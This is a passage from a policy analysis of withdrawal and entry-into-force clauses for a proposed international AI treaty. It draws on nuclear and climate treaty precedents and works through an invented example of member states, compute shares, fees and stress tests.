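| United States from the Paris Agreement | One year, after three years in the agreement | Left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 | The UN climate convention, for the time being |
| United States from the UN climate convention | One year | Announced on 7 January 2026, so it cannot take effect before January 2027 | All of the convention's duties until the exit takes effect |

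North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the notice almost ten years later, it claimed it had only one day left to wait. Many states thought it had to start a new three-month notice period, and the NPT's parties have never settled North Korea's status. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and in 2024 the IAEA's member states were still adopting resolutions on its NPT safeguards agreement.

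North Korea's clearest remaining obligations come from a series of Security Council resolutions, which do not depend on the NPT. In a November 2026 speech, the IAEA's head said that the country's continuing nuclear programme clearly violated them and described an expansion of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* reported. The resolutions have therefore not stopped the programme, but they give other states a legal basis for sanctions.

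Canada left the Kyoto Protocol because its emissions were well above its target and, according to its environment minister, complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The exit took effect 16 days before the target period ended, so Canada never had to buy credits for the shortfall. An AI agreement could prevent this by keeping a state responsible, even after it leaves, for its compliance in every year, or part of a year, in which it was a member.

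The Paris Agreement's longer waiting period made some difference the first time the United States withdrew. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States could not give notice until November 2019, and it left the day after the 2020 election. It rejoined within weeks of his successor taking office. The second withdrawal took only a year because the initial three-year period had already ended.

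In late November 2026, the United States is still a party to the climate convention, though it has not behaved like a committed one. In April 2025, while both the convention and the Paris Agreement still bound it, the government missed the deadline for its yearly emissions inventory. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so once the United States leaves the convention, a later president would have to rejoin it before rejoining the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require a new Senate vote.

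The notice period for withdrawal should be much longer than a training run. A large site could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three months, so three months' notice would give the other members little time to respond once they learned of a planned run. A year is more reasonable, provided that inspections continue until the last day. A government that thinks it is about to lose a race may not wait a year, and then the notice period helps only by making the breach obvious.

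### Leaving membership but keeping the baseline

Under the climate agreements, a state can leave the Paris Agreement and remain in the convention, but leaving the convention takes it out of both. The AI treaty can connect membership and the baseline in the same way. If Part II contains the baseline and Parts III to V contain the members' other duties, a clause could read:

> A member may withdraw from Parts III to V by giving the Depositary one year's written notice. It remains bound by Part II as a State that has accepted that Part alone. It may give separate notice of withdrawal from Part II only after it has left Parts III to V, and that withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice. After either withdrawal, the State must still warn other States of incidents that began before the withdrawal, and the chips it received as a member remain subject to inspection.

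Suppose Kestria has become a full member and gives notice on 1 March 2030 that it is withdrawing from membership. It must admit inspectors everywhere until 1 March 2031. It then loses its vote and access to the members' confidential reports, but it still keeps its contact point, files its register and receives incident warnings. If it also wants to leave the baseline, it can give notice on 1 March 2031 and leave a year later.

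The second year is useful because a new government often wants to leave an agreement that its predecessor joined, while officials on both sides still need to warn each other about stolen models and attacks on hospitals. The second exit also requires a separate notice, so the government has to defend it on its merits, which is harder because a telephone number that other countries can call in an emergency is much more difficult to campaign against than foreign inspectors.

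The last sentence of the clause will cause the most argument. It follows many item-specific nuclear agreements, under which inspections continue for as long as the supplied material or equipment remains in use. In 2009, the Security Council also encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to demand their goods back from a buyer that left its safeguards agreement. Chips lose their value within years, so a right to inspect them would burden Kestria for far less time than a similar right over a reactor. Kestria could still object that foreigners may inspect the machines its hospitals run on even after it has left. The members should put the condition in every sales contract so that Kestria can see it before buying.

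### Why a state may still leave both

Drafters could try to make the baseline permanent by leaving out a right to withdraw, which has worked at least once. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty without a withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties agreed. North Korea remained a party and submitted a report three years later, though the treaty has done little for its people.

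A permanent baseline would probably attract fewer states, because governments are reluctant to accept a duty they can never give up, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. It would also bring the members little benefit, since a state that has decided to ignore its duties will not send useful warnings just because the treaty forbids it to leave.

A state that withdraws from both membership and the short list of commitments remains responsible for breaches it committed while the treaty bound it, and Resolution 1540 still forbids it to support terrorists who seek weapons of mass destruction. Members can also stop selling it chips from the day it leaves.

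## A worked example: one baseline, one intermediate status and three applicant states

Some weaknesses in these rules appear only when one agreement combines all the rules. This section uses an invented agreement, with invented members, applicants, votes and fees. It is larger than the twelve-party treaty that Kestria considered joining. The example assumes a world with 193 states and advanced chips whose total computing power equals that of 20 million Nvidia H100s.

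| Group (invented) | States | Chips | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | 24 | 17 million | 85% |
| Adherents | 70 | 2 million | 10% |
| All other states | 99 | 1 million | 5% |

Members have the baseline duties too, so the baseline covers 95% of the world's compute, while the full duties cover 85%.

### The terms of the invented agreement

The baseline contains the four duties that passed the selection test:

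1. Each State requires companies on its territory to report serious AI incidents to it promptly, and warns every affected State within three days of learning of one.
2. Each State keeps a contact point that other States can reach at any hour.
3. Each State registers every site on its territory that holds, or is being built to hold, more than 1,000 advanced chips.
4. No State knowingly helps non-state actors to use AI to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

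A state accepts the baseline by written notice and pays nothing. After a year of keeping its commitments, it can become a cooperating non-member, the agreement's intermediate status. It may then attend and speak at members' meetings, and it gets remote access to powerful models. It can also buy large numbers of advanced chips if it meets the same verified standards as a member. The status lasts unless 16 of the 24 members vote to end it for a breach they name.

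A full member has a vote and must report large training runs. If a developer on its territory trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the member must also admit inspectors and have the model tested before release. Members try to decide on each applicant by consensus. If they have not agreed after 90 days, they vote, and 16 votes are enough to admit the applicant.

Each member pays $100,000 a year plus $1 for every chip on its territory, which raises $19.4 million from the original 24. A cooperating non-member pays half of what a member with the same number of chips would pay.

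### Two rules for entry into force

The drafters considered two rules for when the agreement would take effect. The 30-state rule could be met by any 30 states, while the compute rule required 30 states that together had at least 70% of the world's compute. The table applies both rules to different groups of early joiners. An "average adherent" has one-seventieth of the adherents' combined 10% of the world's compute.

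| States that join first (invented) | Number of states | Share of compute | In force under the 30-state rule? | In force under the compute rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small states with 200 chips each | 30 | 0.03% | Yes | No |
| Average adherents | 30 | 4.3% | Yes | No |
| Every state except the 24 members | 169 | 15% | Yes | No |
| The 24 members alone | 24 | 85% | No | No |
| The 24 members and six average adherents | 30 | 85.9% | Yes | Yes |

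Under the 30-state rule, the agreement could take effect with 0.03% of the world's compute and none of the states that host the main developers. The 30 small states would have working contact points but few warnings to send, since most serious incidents would probably begin elsewhere. They could also decide the form of the register before any state with large data centres had joined.

The compute rule prevents this, but it lets any group with more than 30% of the world's compute block the agreement from taking effect. A state whose ratification would complete the 70% also gains bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol similarly required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and refused to join, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about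 17% and ratified in November 2004.

Neither rule lets the 24 members start alone, although they have 85% of the compute. A separate rule for each part of the agreement would probably be best. The baseline could take effect once any 30 states accept it, and the members' duties once 15 states that together hold 70% of the compute accept them. Small states could then exchange contacts and warnings early without anyone claiming that the limits on frontier developers were in force.

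### State A hosts chips for foreign firms

State A has 60,000 chips in three data centres of 20,000 each. Foreign firms own the chips and rent the buildings, and no frontier developer has its headquarters there. The government wants more chips but doesn't want a full member's duties, so it accepts the baseline and, a year later, becomes a cooperating non-member.

State A reports on all three sites every 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the sites should use about 84 megawatts in total. Stricter reporting begins at 25,000 chips on one site, and State A avoids it because each of its sites has fewer. But a firm that linked all three sites would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days at half the chips' peak speed. The register should therefore count sites together if one operator can link them.

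Members also need to check State A's figures against other countries' records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips, more than State A has. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

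State A could also let sellers confirm electronically where its new chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in such methods among American policymakers, although the study it discusses also found limits to what they can do. Even a reliable location check would not reveal what a customer is training.

### State B publishes open-weight models

State B has 300,000 chips and a developer whose open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones. The developer's largest training run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government applies for full membership because it wants a vote on the rules that will affect the developer.

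One member, a rival of State B, objects. If admission required unanimity, this objection would block the application. Even without a rival, if each member independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the application would have only a 62% chance of succeeding. After 90 days, the members vote 17 to 4 in favour, with three abstentions, and State B joins. The rival may withhold its confidential reports from State B but must still send it incident warnings.

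State B's duties are fairly light at first because its developer is below the threshold. It files its register, reports large training runs and sends incident warnings. It may keep letting the developer publish models, since the agreement has no general ban on open weights. The members that voted against State B have a reasonable complaint, because anyone can download a model from State B without appearing in any register.

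### State C has 200 chips

State C accepts the baseline by sending a letter. It names an officer in its cybersecurity team as its contact point and files a one-page form each year confirming that it has no large site. It doesn't want to go further, and the members don't press it to.

State C's 200 chips would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so State C could not realistically train a frontier model, but it could run one. If a copy of State B's latest model needs 16 chips, State C can run 12 copies at once. If criminals gained control of those copies, other governments would need to reach State C's contact point. Calculations of compute coverage do not include the benefit of having that contact point, only the 0.001 percentage points that State C adds.

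| | State A (invented) | State B (invented) | State C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it signs | A notice accepting the baseline, then an agreement on the intermediate status | An instrument of accession to the whole treaty | A notice accepting the baseline |
| What it reports | Incidents, and three sites every 90 days | Incidents, large sites every 90 days and large training runs | Incidents, and a one-page form each year |
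| What it receives | Warnings, training, a seat without a vote, remote access to models, and chips if it meets the verified standards | Warnings, a vote, joint research, confidential test results and access to chips | Warnings, training and help with adapting open models |
| What it pays each year | $80,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |

After the three states join, 25 members hold 86.5% of the world's compute and 72 adherents, including State A, hold 10.3%. The baseline therefore covers 96.8%, up from 95%.

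### What happens if State A grows to 400,000 chips

Suppose a foreign firm builds a site for 340,000 more chips in State A, while the number of chips elsewhere stays the same. State A then has 400,000 chips, and its share of world compute rises from 0.3% to about 2%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had a similar capacity, 386,000 H100-equivalents, at the end of 2024. If one firm could use all 400,000 chips together, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days.

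State A moves automatically to the strictest level of reporting when construction begins, and its yearly payment rises to $250,000.

The full duties now cover 85.1% of the world's compute, down from 86.5%, because the new chips are outside the member states. Baseline coverage rises slightly to 96.9%, but this figure is misleading because the baseline gives nobody the right to inspect the new site, even though State A has promised to register it and warn others about incidents there.

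The members' influence over State A depends on who sells it the chips. If their companies supply the new site, State A must meet the same verified standards as a member for all its chips, including the old ones. The share of compute under full duties or equivalent checks then reaches 87%. If a rival group supplies the chips without these conditions, the members have only the register and whatever they can learn from outside.

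### What happens if State B's developer crosses the threshold

Suppose nine developers, all in member states, have trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP. State B's developer becomes the tenth by training a model on 50,000 chips for about 47 days. State B immediately takes on the duties to admit inspectors and have the model tested.

No chips have moved, so coverage by compute doesn't change, but the rules for frontier models now cover all ten developers. If State B had accepted only the baseline, the rules would have covered nine, and the tenth could have published its model without an outside test.

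State B might leave to avoid the tests, but it must give a year's notice, so it would still have to test the model that had just crossed the threshold. Its exit would reduce coverage under the full duties to 85%. Baseline coverage would stay at 96.8% if State B kept its baseline duties, but would fall to 95.3% if those duties ended with membership.

The developer could also avoid crossing the threshold. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, or about 31% in four months. A developer four months behind could therefore use slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that took 1.4 × 10²⁶. The members would need to vote to bring such a model under the heavier duties, and State B's government would probably argue against doing so.

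### What happens if a member with 20% of compute leaves

A member with 4 million chips gives notice and leaves a year later. The full duties then cover 66.5% of the world's compute, down from 86.5%. The survival clause keeps the departing state bound by the baseline for at least another year.

| Stress test (invented) | Full duties before | Full duties after | Baseline before | Baseline after, if it survives withdrawal | Baseline after, if it ends with membership |
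|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A grows to 400,000 chips | 86.5% | 85.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| State B's developer crosses the threshold, and State B stays | 86.5% | 86.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| State B's developer crosses the threshold, and State B leaves | 86.5% | 85.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| A member with 20% of compute leaves | 86.5% | 66.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 76.8% |

The survival clause preserves 20 percentage points of baseline coverage in the last test. It preserves inspections only for chips that the departing state received as a member. Other governments could still expect warnings about incidents in that state, but they would no longer know much about what its developers were training.

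The members' share of compute also falls below the 70% that brought the agreement's duties into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless it provides otherwise. That article does not mention shares of compute, so the invented agreement should state that its duties continue.

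The departure also costs the organisation $4.1 million a year, about a fifth of its income. The register has its own account, but the remaining members would have to pay more or employ fewer inspectors.

### Checking the invented shares against current estimates

The actual distribution is much more unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries.

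Earlier and later figures are similar. Epoch AI's shares for AI clusters in May 2025 are about the same as those from the UN's scientific panel. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves the United States with about 69%.

| Estimate | United States | China | Most an agreement could cover without the United States | Most it could cover without China |
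|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Epoch AI, clusters in May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 25% | 85% |
| Europe 2031, projection for 2031 | About 69% | 15% | 31% | 85% |

The invented membership therefore cannot reach 85% without the United States. If both the United States and China are members, the other 22 would need to provide only 3% on the figures since 2022. If the United States is a member but China is not, the other 23 would need to provide 13 of the 18 percentage points held by all other countries. On the 2025 figures, they would need to provide all of the other countries' share, which 23 states could not do.

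On the figures since 2022, the compute rule would also work differently, because the United States could meet the 70% requirement alone and no group of states could meet it without the United States. In practice, the rule would mean "the United States and any 29 other states", and China could not block the agreement. Drafters who want to require both countries would need a threshold above 90%, which would let many smaller groups block the agreement too. Naming the two countries would be simpler, but it would give each an obvious veto.

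No known country has a 20% share like the invented member's. If China, whose actual share is 10%, left the enlarged invented agreement, the full duties would still cover 76.5%. If the United States, whose share is 72%, left instead, they would cover only 14.5%. After a US departure, baseline coverage would stay at 96.8% with the survival clause but fall to 24.8% without it. The clause is therefore far more valuable than the invented test suggests, but the United States may also be less willing to accept it.

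These conclusions do not depend on very precise data. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Using the top of that range instead of the median of 660,000 would shift about 5% of the world total. That could change the role of smaller members, but an agreement still would not reach 70% without the United States.

Results for individual applicants are more sensitive. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, close to the invented 20 million. But Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If State A took two years to reach 400,000 chips and the rest of the world grew at that rate, State A's share would stay at about 0.3%. Its new site would still be large enough to train a frontier model, so a threshold based on shares would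 miss it. The same growth would also make the 1,000-chip reporting limit apply to an increasing number of ordinary facilities.

The count also depends on whether the unit is chips or H100-equivalents. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's data. If State A's 60,000 chips were Google's TPUv7, each with about 2.3 times an H100's computing power on paper, they would count as 138,000 H100-equivalents, and each of its sites would exceed the 25,000 limit. H100-equivalents can also understate a chip's usefulness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that Nvidia's H20 counts for little in this unit but is arguably better than an H100 at running models for users.

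The largest uncertainty for State A is whether the chips it hosts count as its own. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including any chips they own abroad. If compute counted for the owner's country, State A would have none. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a company is headquartered from where it operates, and warns that neither establishes government control. For inspections and the register, chips should count for the host country, because it controls access to the building. The entry-into-force rule should use the same method and a fixed list of shares, or governments will argue about State A's 60,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.
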